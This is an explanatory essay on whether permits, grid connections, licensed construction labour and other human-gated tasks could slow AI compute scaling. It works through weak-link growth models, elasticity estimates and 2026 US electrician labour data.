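# Human-Gated Tasks as a Limit on AI Scaling: Labour, Permits, Construction and Sign-Off

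## What does it mean to say that human-gated tasks could cap AI scaling?

Over the past decade, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have improved their systems largely by using more compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. Compute comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the hundred thousand in data centres, buildings that house computers and the equipment to power and cool them. Scaling means adding compute to get better AI, or more of it. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year.

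Chips cannot be used without a building, a power supply and permission to operate, and all of these depend on human-gated tasks. A human-gated task needs a person, either because machines cannot yet do it or because the law requires a person to do it. Gated inputs are what these tasks supply to a project, such as an electrician's hours, a permit or a signature. The argument for a cap is that gated inputs will grow more slowly than the money and chips going into AI, so each further unit of compute will cost more or arrive later. The marginal cost of scaling, meaning the cost of one extra unit of compute, has two parts, money and waiting time.

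Delays are probably a larger worry than higher costs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion going to computer hardware and $14 billion to everything else, including construction labour and land. If that $14 billion doubled, the total would rise by about a third, and a company that expects large profits might accept the increase. But without a substation, the $30 billion of hardware would have no power.

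### Two kinds of gate

Today's machines can't do some tasks, such as pulling cable through a half-built hall where every corner is different. Machines might do other tasks well enough, but the law requires a person to do them or take responsibility for them, as when a county board votes on a land-use change.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, separate three barriers to automating work: the thinking an activity demands, the physical handling it involves, and the rules that restrict AI's part in it. They used three language models to score 23,850 work activities from 923 American occupations on each barrier. They estimate that statutory regulation blocks AI from 8.0% of US labour time and that professional standards block a further 11.5%, though these percentages are rough because language models did the labelling. Separating the barriers matters more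 than the figures because the barriers change at different speeds: AI's reasoning improves within months, robots improve more slowly, and law changes over years or decades. They believe reliable automation of physical handling in unpredictable places, which covers most construction work, is still years away.

The gates apply to individual tasks, so one job can contain several gates as well as tasks that software can do. Software can diagnose a faulty heating system, because that is mostly reasoning, but repairing it takes hands. A single task can also have both a physical and a legal gate. *Human-by-Law* (Rinehart, 2026) points out that electricians and crane operators do work that robots do badly and also need licences. A robot that learned to wire a switchboard would still not be licensed to do it.

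The law may change slowly on average, but it can also loosen or tighten overnight, faster than robotics research could change which tasks need people. In September 2025 the EPA (2025), the US environmental regulator, announced guidance that lets builders lay cement pads and do similar work before they hold an air permit. In April 2026 the Oklahoma City Council passed an emergency moratorium on applications for new data centres, which Foley & Lardner's *Data Center Development Series* presents as a warning to developers.

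### From money to a running data centre

Suppose a company has the money to build a one-gigawatt data centre campus, which would draw about as much electricity as Seattle. The table follows the project from there. Its entries on approvals draw on *Data Center Zoning & Land Use Considerations*, a checklist from AGC, the American contractors' trade association.

| Step | What happens | Does it need a person? |
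|---|---|---|
| Site | The developer finds land with power nearby and buys or leases it | Partly: software can search, but an owner must agree to sell |
| Zoning | Local government checks its land-use rules, often holds hearings, and grants or refuses a rezoning or special-use permit | Yes, by law |
| Air permit | A regulator reviews the emissions of on-site turbines and backup engines | Yes, by law |
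| Interconnection (the study, agreement and construction needed to connect to the grid) | The utility studies the new load, negotiates a contract and upgrades lines or substations | Yes: officials and engineers approve, crews build |
| Construction | Crews put up the buildings, the cooling plant and the electrical system | Yes: machines cannot yet do most of it, and some trades need licences |
| Chips | The developer orders chips, and factories make and ship them | Little, while existing factories have room; a new factory needs its own permits and builders |
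| Commissioning | Crews install racks and cables and test power, cooling and fire systems; inspectors approve | Yes, for both reasons |

Large data-centre campuses typically require rezoning, special-use approvals or other reviews in which officials have a real choice, according to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Data center development* (2026). Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* explains that the strictest federal air-permitting programmes apply once a site's potential emissions pass a threshold, even if its actual emissions stay lower.

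Many of these steps overlap. A developer can order chips during construction and apply for some permits before the funding arrives, so the opening date depends on the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) gives 18 to 36 months as the typical time to build a data centre, against 5 to 10 years for the grid. AGC's range for utility coordination and construction is shorter, at 24 to more than 60 months, but also extends well past the time a building takes. Epoch AI assumes by default that fitting out, installing racks and connecting the network take 150 days after the roof is on. If a substation takes 48 months, a company that cuts its construction time from 24 months to 12 still opens in month 48.

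These durations also vary with effort. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, had around 3,000 workers on site in July 2025 and was scheduled to take about two years. xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, after hearing that it would take two years.

### Returns to scale, and why scaling laws are something else

Returns to scale describe how much output grows when all inputs grow together. Take a company with ten connected sites, each with power for 10,000 chips, so that it runs 100,000 chips in all. If it doubles everything, to twenty sites and 200,000 chips, it has twice the compute. Economists call this constant returns to scale. If it doubles the chips and stays at ten sites, 200,000 chips compete for power that can run 100,000, and half of them stay in their boxes. As a formula:

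compute = the smaller of (chips) and (10,000 × sites)

Up to 100,000 chips, each extra chip adds a chip's worth of compute. After that it adds nothing until somebody connects another site.

Real sites are less rigid. An operator can get more compute from the same grid connection by replacing old chips with new ones that do more work per watt. Returns to chips then diminish but don't drop to zero. Still, a process that doubles its output when every input doubles can have sharply diminishing returns when one input lags. The claim that twice the money buys twice the compute assumes that every input can be bought equally quickly.

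"Scaling laws" describe how a model's prediction error falls as more compute is used to train it, which is a separate matter from how fast compute can be added. The error falls roughly as a small power of compute. With an illustrative exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%, and the next 11% cut takes ten times as much again. Small drops in error can still go with large gains in what a model can do. The curve would flatten in this way even if data centres could be built without delay, so disappointing gains from a larger model are not evidence that human-gated tasks are limiting scaling. The two effects compound, however, because if each further improvement takes ten times the compute, any delay in adding compute delays every improvement.

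### What might be capped, and what a cap would be

People who argue over a cap often mean different things by it. Human-gated tasks affect the growth of compute most directly, because a data centre can't open without permits and electricians. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment, projects that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts, and estimates that supply efforts will probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts. It concludes that energy is unlikely to stop compute scaling before the end of the decade.

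AI research progress doesn't depend only on the number of chips, because researchers also find ways to get more out of the chips they have. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), physical compute limits which capabilities a developer can deploy, but it doesn't directly change how strongly AI speeds up its own improvement at a given level of capability. That assumption is disputable. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that a compute slowdown would slow research too, since developers would run fewer or smaller experiments and find new algorithms less easily.

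Human-gated tasks also limit the value of AI once it is in use. These tasks fall to different people, such as teachers, surgeons and the doctors who must make final diagnoses, so a robot electrician would speed up data centre construction without removing these limits. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near that much more productive because somebody still has to decide what to compute. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of the published version of Jones's essay, adds that software spending is about 2% of the US economy, so even free software would raise output only modestly.

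The word "cap" is just as loose. It can mean slower growth. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, which runs from deciding to build something to first using it. Working from mid-2025 spending, it calculated that this would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. Part of that delay comes from investors who wait to see returns before they commit more, which is not a human gate in the sense used here. A cap can also mean that compute grows on schedule but each unit costs more.

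The strongest meaning is a permanent ceiling. Körding and Marinescu come closest to this in *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, where they describe "intelligence saturation", in which the returns to added intelligence eventually level off if physical capacity stays fixed. They then add that if physical capacity grows slowly, the result is slower growth and not a plateau. A reader commenting on the article objects that a capable enough AI could design robots and the factories to make them, so physical capacity would grow quickly. A permanent ceiling therefore requires a gated input that stops growing for good, but electricians, permits and grid connections all increase, if slowly.

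### Baumol's cost disease

The reasoning is much older than modern AI. *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) divides the economy into activities where output per hour of work keeps rising, such as manufacturing, and activities where it barely can, such as teaching or live music. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour, and audiences would object to cutting that. Wages in the two sectors have to move together in the long run, or the musicians would leave for the factories. So as factories become more productive, the quintet's wages rise while its output stays the same, and the cost of each performance grows without limit. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

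Baumol then asked what happens if people insist on consuming the two kinds of output in fixed proportion. More and more workers must move into the slow sector, and the growth rate of the whole economy falls as

r / (1 + Ke^(rt))

where r is productivity growth in the fast sector, t is time and K is the starting ratio of workers in the slow sector to workers in the fast one. With r at 2% a year and workers split evenly at the start, growth begins at 1%, falls to about 0.5% after fifty years and to about 0.2% after a hundred.

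This result depends on the fixed proportion. Baumol expected a slow product that buyers can do without to shrink into a luxury, as fine pottery had, and it then does not limit growth. Whether a gated input could cap AI scaling likewise depends on whether developers can do without it.

Aghion, Jones and Jones apply Baumol's idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They argue that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They consider the production of goods and the production of ideas separately, and find that automating only some tasks does not make growth explode when other inputs substitute poorly for the remaining human work. When substitution is easier, partial automation can be enough to make growth explode. They also list limits that don't come from human work. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while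 power plants have made modest gains and face physical limits on their efficiency.

Both works concern whole economies, and their logic is somewhat weaker when applied to one industry. An economy is limited to the workers it has, but data-centre builders can hire electricians away from housing or offices. The industry can therefore grow faster than the supply of its gated inputs for a while by taking a larger share of them.

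### The argument, step by step

Put in full, the case for a cap runs as follows.

1. Better AI, or more of it, requires more compute, because improved software cannot deliver the same gains on existing chips.
2. More compute requires more data centres, which need more skilled workers than the trades can supply at the pace developers want.
3. Data centres also need permits, grid connections and local approval, which take longer to obtain than a building takes to put up.
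4. Developers cannot get round these shortages by paying more, moving elsewhere or generating their own power.
5. The marginal cost of scaling therefore rises, in money, in waiting time or in both.
6. AI and robots will not take over the physical work soon enough to relieve the shortage.
7. Legislators and regulators will not soon let machines do the work that the law reserves to people, or give the formal approvals known as sign-off.
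8. So compute grows more slowly than money and chip supply would allow, and AI research and the value of AI in use slow down with it.

Slower growth in compute would not necessarily slow AI research. If better software gets large gains out of existing chips, research could continue at speed through a construction bottleneck. How long a cap lasts depends on the claims about robots and law. If they hold for five years, the result is a delay. The argument leads to a ceiling only if they hold indefinitely and the supply of gated inputs also stays flat.

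## How can a few slow tasks hold back everything else?

In most standard models of economic growth, however, AI that can do people's work makes growth accelerate without limit. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews these models and the objections to them. It defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% in a year, about ten times the usual rate in rich countries, and gives roughly even odds that widespread automation will cause it this century.

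They argue that an economy can invest its output in more machines but not in more workers, so each new machine has less of a worker's time to run it and adds less output than the one before. If AI systems can do the workers' jobs, investment can add labour as well as machines (economists say labour becomes "accumulable"). Doubling both roughly doubles output, and some of the extra output funds research that makes every machine and worker more productive. Doubling the inputs therefore more than doubles output, which funds still more inputs, so the growth rate rises.

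New ideas get harder to find, which slows this loop. But using an estimate of research productivity for the US economy, Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth accelerates even if doubling the machines and AI workers raises output by only about 60%. They get a similar result with no technical progress. If the human brain does about 10^15 operations per second, then at 2023 hardware prices an AI system that matches one worker costs about $15,000, and an economy that invests a fifth of its output grows by more than 30% a year. If the brain does ten times as many operations, explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices.

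These results depend on AI replacing people across most or all of the economy. They would be different if AI replaced people in nine tasks out of ten.

### How easily one task can stand in for another

Economists usually do that calculation with a constant-elasticity production function. It divides production into a great many equally important tasks, numbered from 0 to 1, and gives total output R from r(i), the amount done of each task i:

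R = [ ∫ r(i)^((σ−1)/σ) di ]^(σ/(σ−1))

The integral is an average over all the tasks. The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a producer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is 0.5 and electricians' hours become 10% more expensive relative to machine hours, builders use about 5% fewer electricians' hours per machine hour.

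The arithmetic is easiest at σ = 0.5, because the exponent is then −1 and output is the harmonic mean of the task amounts, which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. With ten tasks and 100 units done of each, output is 100. If machines then do nine of the tasks in unlimited quantity while the tenth stays at 100 units, the nine reciprocals fall to zero, the average of all ten falls to a tenth of 1/100, and output rises only tenfold, to 1,000.

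Output also stays finite at any σ below 1. The exponent is negative, so an infinite amount of one task adds nothing to the integral, while the tasks that people still do add a positive amount. Above 1, the exponent is positive, and an infinite amount of a single task is enough to make output unlimited.

Jones uses the term "weak links" for slow or scarce tasks that limit total output however fast the other tasks become. Economists also speak of the O-ring theory. Conversable Economist explains that it is named after the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made the seals brittle.

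### The ceiling

To find how high output can go, let L be the number of people, and suppose each produces one unit of whatever task they work on. Without machines, people spread evenly across the tasks, every r(i) equals L, and output is L. Now suppose machines do a share α of the tasks for free, in any quantity.

1. The automated tasks drop out of the integral, as above.
2. All L people move to the remaining tasks, a share 1−α of the total, so each of those tasks gets L/(1−α).
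3. The integral becomes (1−α) × [L/(1−α)]^((σ−1)/σ).
4. Raising this to the power σ/(σ−1) gives the ceiling, L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)).

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) states the ceiling in this form for AI research, where L is the number of human researchers. Erdil and Besiroglu reach an equivalent expression for the whole economy.

With 90% of tasks automated, output can reach at most 10^(1/(1−σ)) times its all-human level. As σ nears 0, this limit approaches ten times, a result computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If a program takes ten hours on one processor and many processors can share only nine hours of that work, the remaining hour limits the speedup to ten times, even with a million processors. The limit rises very quickly as σ increases. The table gives the limit, as a multiple of all-human output, when machines do 90% of tasks for free.

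| σ | People can move to the remaining tasks | People stay with their old tasks |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 18 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 27 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.7 | about 2,150 | about 215 |

The last column covers the case where people can't change tasks. Each remaining task then keeps its original L workers instead of getting ten times as many. The ceiling falls to L(1−α)^(−σ/(1−σ)), a tenth of what it is when workers can move, whatever the value of σ. Near σ = 0, automating nine-tenths of the work for free adds almost nothing.

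A hypothetical data-centre site has 100 workers, ten on each of ten tasks, and extra work on one task cannot make up for a shortfall in another. Machines then take over every task except connecting high-voltage equipment. If all 100 workers can do the connecting, the site goes up ten times as fast. If the law allows only the ten licensed electricians to do it, the site goes up at its old speed. Licensing and slow training therefore lower the limit on the speed-up, even where plenty of people want the work. Given enough years, people do retrain, and the limit moves back towards tenfold.

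Output can grow very fast on its way to a ceiling. Erdil and Besiroglu make this point with an example in which a tenth of tasks stay with people, σ is 0.5 and output rises a hundredfold. An economy growing at 30% a year needs about twelve and a half years to become 27 times larger, and seventeen and a half to become 100 times larger. Economists call such a one-time rise a level effect, to distinguish it from a lasting change in the growth rate, but growth would still look explosive during the rise if it took less than a decade or two.

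Getting close to the ceiling takes an enormous amount of AI labour, though, which runs on compute. In Tadepalli's formula, with σ at 0.5 and 90% of tasks automated, AI labour equal to 100 times the human workforce gives 55 times all-human output, a little over half of the maximum. Erdil and Besiroglu add that if AI supplies only nine times as much input as people did, output can rise tenfold at most, even under full automation. In 2023 they estimated that the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers. Human-gated tasks can thus limit output both directly, as the tasks left unautomated, and indirectly, by limiting how fast anyone can build the data centres that AI labour runs on.

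### Infinite software, 2% richer

In a talk in May 2026, Jones estimated that infinite software would make the United States just 2% richer. The derivation is in Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. If a group of tasks takes a share s of all spending, and machines start doing those tasks without limit while everything else stays as it was, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

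When s is small, the gain is about s × σ/(1−σ). Software is 2% of the economy, so the gain is 2% at σ = 0.5 and 6% at σ = 0.75. Jones and Tonetti do the same calculation for all work that people could do remotely at a computer, which they take to be half of labour income, or a third of GDP. At σ = 0.3, unlimited amounts of this work would raise output by about 19%.

These results depend heavily on the condition that everything else stays as it was. The exponent in this formula assumes that people can't change tasks. If the displaced office workers moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be nearly 50%. The 2% for software covers only the tasks that software does today. If software learned to keep the accounts or run the warehouse, it would take over tasks outside that 2%, so the estimate is best read as the value of perfecting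 what computers already do.

Jones and Tonetti find that improving existing uses of machines has mattered less in the past than finding new ones. In their model, either people or machines do each task, and a firm switches a task to machines once that becomes cheaper. The two methods cost the same at the moment of the switch, so switching adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. In US private business, the difference has been at least 3.6 percentage points a year since 1950.

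One study used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge which ones machines did in each decade. In private business, the share of tasks done by machines rose from a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. The study also modelled what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had never taken on a task they weren't doing in 1950. In that scenario, at least 87% of productivity growth disappears. As machines get far better at their old tasks, those tasks shrink to almost nothing as a share of costs, so further improvement in them adds little to overall productivity.

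The 87% figure is uncertain. It falls to 57% at σ = 0.1, and if ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the measured lead of machines over people almost disappears. The mechanism is more convincing than the number. If it applies to data centres, automating one more job on the building site would be worth more than improving the planning software again.

### Two futures from one model

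Jones and Tonetti also use their model to project growth under two scenarios, with automation producing new ideas and new ideas producing more automation. In the first, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, and growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite around 2060.

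Jones and Tonetti's figures are preliminary and have already changed. The figures used here come from their March draft. Their January draft had income 19% above trend by 2060 in its slower, baseline case. In the fast run, growth reaches just under 10% in the March draft and 13% in the slides for Jones's May talk.

Long-run growth depends on whether the last few tasks are ever automated. If 3% of tasks never are, growth eventually falls back to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their tasks. If machines eventually take over every task, growth explodes. In the slow run, these paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so economists could not tell from decades of growth statistics which one the economy was on.

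### When thinking is cheap and building is not

Jones and Tonetti use one σ for all tasks, whereas Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into two sectors. The intelligence sector contains work that people could do remotely, where AI replaces them easily. The physical sector contains work that requires physical presence, including jobs that take a lot of thought, such as surgery and classroom teaching. Each sector has its own workers and capital, and total output combines the two sectors with a σ below 1.

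In a small example of intelligence saturation, the intelligence and physical sectors have equal weight, σ is 0.5, and each sector produces 100, so total output is 100. Doubling intelligence output to 200 raises the total to 133. Two more doublings raise it to 160 and then 178. With unlimited intelligence, the total would reach only 200, because physical output stays at 100. In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording compares this to a baseball player whose brain becomes infinitely smart but whose arm is still too slow for some pitches.

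As AI takes over the intelligence tasks, people move into physical work, which raises physical output and lifts the limit, as in the ceiling formula. This shift also crowds workers into fewer kinds of job. In the baseline simulation, wages first rise, because cheap intelligence makes physical work more productive, and later fall as the crowding outweighs this gain. If the amount of AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise and then level off instead of falling. If virtual products can easily replace physical ones, output and wages can grow without limit.

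The central question is how easily other work can substitute for the slow tasks, and Kording and Marinescu don't measure this directly. They borrow a value that other economists estimated for capital and labour in manufacturing. Their evidence that returns to intelligence diminish is also indirect. They cite findings that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful, and that each additional researcher adds less to science. These comparisons cover only the narrow range of differences between humans, so they are a weak guide to what millions of copies of an AI system could do. The model is clearer than the evidence behind it, and it is most useful for showing which quantity to measure.

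### How low is σ?

All of these ceilings depend on σ, and most of the evidence concerns σ between capital and labour for whole industries or economies. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that finds an average of 0.3, along with two recent papers that find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on a review of US estimates with a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. Nearly every estimate is below 1, which gives good support to the basic claim that slow tasks hold back fast ones.

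The height of the ceiling depends heavily on σ. If people can move freely between tasks and 90% of tasks are automated, the ceiling is 27 times all-human output at σ = 0.3 and about 2,150 times at 0.7. At 0.87 it is about 49 million times, which is too high to be a limit in practice.

Jones and Tonetti argue that the right value of σ lies at the low end. When wages rise, firms rely more on the tasks that machines already do, and they also hand some human tasks over to machines. Estimates for capital and labour mix the two responses, but σ in the production function counts only the first. The published estimates are therefore upper limits, so Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3. The argument is sound within their model, where automation enters separately. Using their low σ in the ceiling formula without also letting α rise makes the limit look tighter than Jones and Tonetti believe it is.

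Erdil and Besiroglu think only a σ below about one-third would block a massive rise in output, and they doubt that σ is that low. The two pairs of economists therefore disagree mostly about whether σ is just above or just below one-third. Even if it is just below, a 27-fold rise in output would be the largest economic change in history.

Spending on computers gives a separate clue about σ. If σ is below 1, an input that becomes very cheap should take a shrinking share of spending, because people can't use enough more of it to offset the lower price. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of US business income going to computers rose from around 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously over the same years. Their source is from 2024, so it misses much of the recent spending on AI data centres.

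The elasticity may also change as AI spreads. *AI and Scale* (2026) models the fixed cost of training an AI system alongside the cost of running it, and finds that the elasticity between labour and AI starts above 1 and falls below 1 as automation proceeds. The model is calibrated to computer vision and projects automation by 2035 at 23% of firms, which account for 60% of employment. If the pattern is general, people will look easier to replace in the first years of AI adoption than they turn out to be later.

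### Changing the work itself

Critics of the weak-link models accept the algebra but dispute its inputs, most often the fixed list of tasks. The blog Bayesian Investor points out that Jones and Tonetti project forward a long historical trend in which machines take over about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. It argues that AI broke this trend about a decade ago, when systems began to learn things that carry over from one task to another, and that data series ending between 2017 and 2023 stop too early to show the change.

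Jones and Tonetti's model handles new ways of doing old tasks better than it handles new products. Its tasks are broad, such as tilling the soil, which farmers have done by hand, with an ox and with a satellite-steered tractor. A new method enters the model as higher productivity on the existing task. Building a data centre's electrical rooms in a factory and delivering them by lorry would count in the same way. New products are harder to model because, when every task is essential, each added task is another possible point of failure, so an invention may, oddly, reduce output. Jones and Tonetti report that a version with new goods gave many of the same predictions, but they present the simpler model.

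*Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, an essay by an engineer who writes as parrotrobot, is about new goods. As people grow richer, they spend more on goods that are valuable for their weight, such as chips and medical devices, and less on bulk goods. An MRI scanner often costs more than $1 million, largely because its magnet needs specialised equipment that firms make in small numbers, so the price mostly reflects the skilled labour behind that equipment. If AI made skilled labour free, such machines could become cheap and the stock of capital could grow faster than ever before. South Korea's capital stock grew by about 13% a year at its fastest. A reader replied that people would still want to judge what was worth making, and that this takes more time than most forecasts allow.

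The scanner argument applies well to a data centre's chips but poorly to the building itself, because cheaper design won't shorten a planning hearing or free up a construction crew. Still, it weakens any claim that physical things are slow to make simply because they are physical.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises a different problem with Jones and Tonetti's model, which has a single stock of ideas that improves all tasks together. In practice, companies aim their research at whatever is holding them up, because removing a bottleneck pays best. A shortage of electricians, for example, raises their wages and makes a wiring robot worth inventing. This is a good objection, but employers have always wanted to replace their scarcest workers, and the historical pace of automation already includes whatever success they had. The objection therefore holds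 only if AI makes such research more effective than it used to be, which Coey thinks plausible but illustrates only with anecdotes.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, a kind of labour that grows with investment. This restores the accumulable labour that Erdil and Besiroglu begin with. It could relieve the main drag on growth, the slow improvement of human work, but only for tasks that digital workers can do and are legally allowed to do. Coey concedes that proposing extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

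### The last few tasks

As the human share of tasks, 1−α, falls to zero, the ceiling on output rises to infinity at every value of σ, and most of the rise comes at the end. At σ = 0.3, moving from 90% automation to 99% lifts the ceiling from 27 times all-human output to about 720 times. The blog Bayesian Investor concludes that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Energy and other physical limits would then be the weak links. The blog forecasts general-purpose robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Almost all of this disagreement is about when robots will arrive.

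Growth could be explosive even if machines never take over every task. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models automation that relies on data and finds that, where the economy heads towards full automation, the share of tasks done by people shrinks ever more slowly. Growth is still explosive once capital accumulates, because the limit that the remaining human tasks place on output keeps rising.

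The formula gives a hard limit only if some share of tasks stays human permanently, which the law can require no matter what machines learn to do. As a rough calculation, suppose the 8% of US labour time in Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's estimate stayed closed to AI permanently and machines did everything else for free. At σ = 0.3, output could reach at most about 37 times the all-human level if anyone could do the reserved work, and about 3 times if only the people who do it now could.

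## Are there enough skilled workers to build the data centres?

The limits in the last section are tightest when people can't move into the work that machines leave undone. Wiring a data centre is close to that case, because most American states license electricians and the usual apprenticeship takes four or five years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' guide *Electricians*.

### Who builds a data centre

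Heavy-equipment operators and labourers level the ground and pour the foundations, then ironworkers put up the frame. Once the roof is on, electricians, pipefitters and sheet-metal workers install the power and cooling equipment, often working around each other in the same corridors. Telecommunications and fire-alarm installers follow them. In the last stage, commissioning, engineers and technicians test each machine and then the whole system, typically using electric heaters in place of the servers and switching off the mains to see whether the backup takes over.

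Electricians are on site for nearly the whole build. They lay buried conduit before the floor goes down, then connect every transformer, switchboard, battery room and rack. Operators duplicate much of this equipment so that one failure doesn't stop the servers, and the second set needs wiring too. Electricians also set up temporary systems for testing and commissioning, according to BuildOps' *The Talent War Behind the Data Center Construction Boom*, an article from a company that sells to contractors. Final testing can't start until the wiring is finished, so a shortage of electricians delays the project near its end, when the developer has already paid for almost everything else.

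The electricians' union estimates that 45% to 70% of a data centre's construction budget goes to electrical subcontractors, according to KSAT's *Data center boom strains Texas homebuilders’ need for electricians* (2026). That money usually covers cable and switchgear as well as wages, so electricians' wages make up a smaller share of the budget.

### The workforce for a gigawatt

Chmura, a company that sells labour-market data, estimates that one 64-megawatt building takes 1.1 million hours of site work over 20 months, or about 317 full-time workers on average and 750 at the peak (YazdanPanah, 2026, *The Real Bottleneck for Data Centers Isn’t Power, It’s People*). The peak matters more than the average. In the Midwestern region that Chmura used as a test, only ironworkers and mechanical insulators looked scarce with 300 workers on site, but with 750, ten occupations came under pressure, including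 electricians and pipefitters. The article also repeats another study's range of 0.7 to 2 workers per megawatt, which would give this building at most 128 workers and doesn't fit Chmura's hours.

If labour scales in proportion to capacity, a gigawatt takes about 17 million hours of site work, or roughly 4,100 people working full time for two years. The peak would be about 11,700 workers if every building peaked at the same time, but builders can stagger the buildings to avoid that, and the reported numbers are somewhat lower. Oracle, which is developing the Abilene campus for OpenAI, credits it with 9,000 construction jobs, according to Texas Public Radio's *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (2026), though that may count everyone hired rather than the number on site on one day. *Data Centers* (Reynolds, 2026), an account of a contractors' convention, puts the peak on today's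 campuses at 10,000 or more workers.

At an assumed $100 an hour, including overtime, benefits, lodging and the contractor's margin, these hours of site labour cost roughly $1.7 billion per gigawatt. That is 12% of the $14 billion that Epoch AI allows for everything except computer hardware, and 4% of the $44 billion total. The estimate excludes labour in the factories that make the equipment.

Tripling the hourly cost of labour would add about $3.4 billion, or 8% of the total. If the $30 billion of hardware loses its value over five years, each month it sits idle wastes about half a billion dollars. A developer would gain from tripling everybody's pay if that opened the site more than seven months sooner. Few other employers could justify such a raise, which is why data centres usually outbid them for electricians.

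### The American labour market in 2026

Press coverage most often quotes an estimate by Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC), a trade association with more than 23,000 members, that the construction industry must attract 349,000 workers in 2026. According to ABC's announcement, reprinted in Construction Executive as *Construction Industry Must Attract 349,000 Workers in 2026 Despite Macroeconomic Headwinds* (2026), its model converts each additional $1 billion of forecast construction spending into about 3,450 jobs, a ratio based on past spending and employment. The model then takes account of vacancies, unemployment in the industry and expected retirements. Anirban Basu, ABC's chief economist, attributes most of the 2026 figure to retirements, despite the AI buildout.

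The 349,000 figure is a hiring target for all types of construction, equal to about 4% of the industry's workforce, not a count of unfilled data-centre jobs. It also changes a lot with spending forecasts. *Construction Industry Needs 439,000 New Workers by 2025* (Raffetto, 2025) reported that ABC then expected the industry to need 499,000 workers in 2026. ABC's figure was more than half a million in both 2023 and 2024, according to Construction Dive's *Construction’s new worker demand drops to 350,000 in 2026*. ABC's members employ construction workers and benefit from a larger supply of them, and its president used the announcement to ask Congress for a new visa system.

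Official statistics are better evidence of scarcity. Construction unemployment fell to 3.2% in November 2026, the lowest for any November since at least 2000, according to Contractor's *Construction Unemployment Falls to 3.2%, Putting Pressure on Wages* (2026). The industry added 93,000 jobs over the year, 87% of them in specialist trades outside housebuilding, the category that includes most data-centre electricians, while housebuilding lost jobs. Contractor's *Construction Employment Dips by 3,000 in October* reported that hourly earnings in construction rose 4.7% in the year to October, against 3.1% across all industries. Workers are hard to find, but a severe national shortage would probably have raised pay faster.

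Builders seem to be moving workers between projects more than recruiting new ones. Spending on data-centre construction reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the rate a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026). At ABC's ratio, an increase of about $50 billion would create more than 170,000 jobs, yet the whole industry added 93,000. Part of the gap may be because data centres need fewer workers per dollar than other buildings.

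The United States had 821,000 electrician jobs in 2025, with median pay of $63,190 a year, or $30.38 an hour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) survey gives a lower count of 757,220 because it excludes the self-employed. Its pay figures exclude overtime, so they understate what electricians earn on a busy site. If we assume for illustration that 4,000 of the 10,000 workers at a gigawatt campus are electricians, they would be 0.5% of the national total but nearly 6% of the 71,000 in Texas.

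The shortage is therefore mostly regional. Iacobacci (2026), in *US Data Centre Boom Raises Costs Across Construction Markets*, finds that construction costs in the main data-centre markets are rising about twice as fast as the national average. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has called the shortage of electricians the main problem slowing the company's American expansion. Fortune also cites a Bloomberg report, which Oracle disputes, that Oracle had moved some completion dates from 2027 to 2028, partly for lack of labour.

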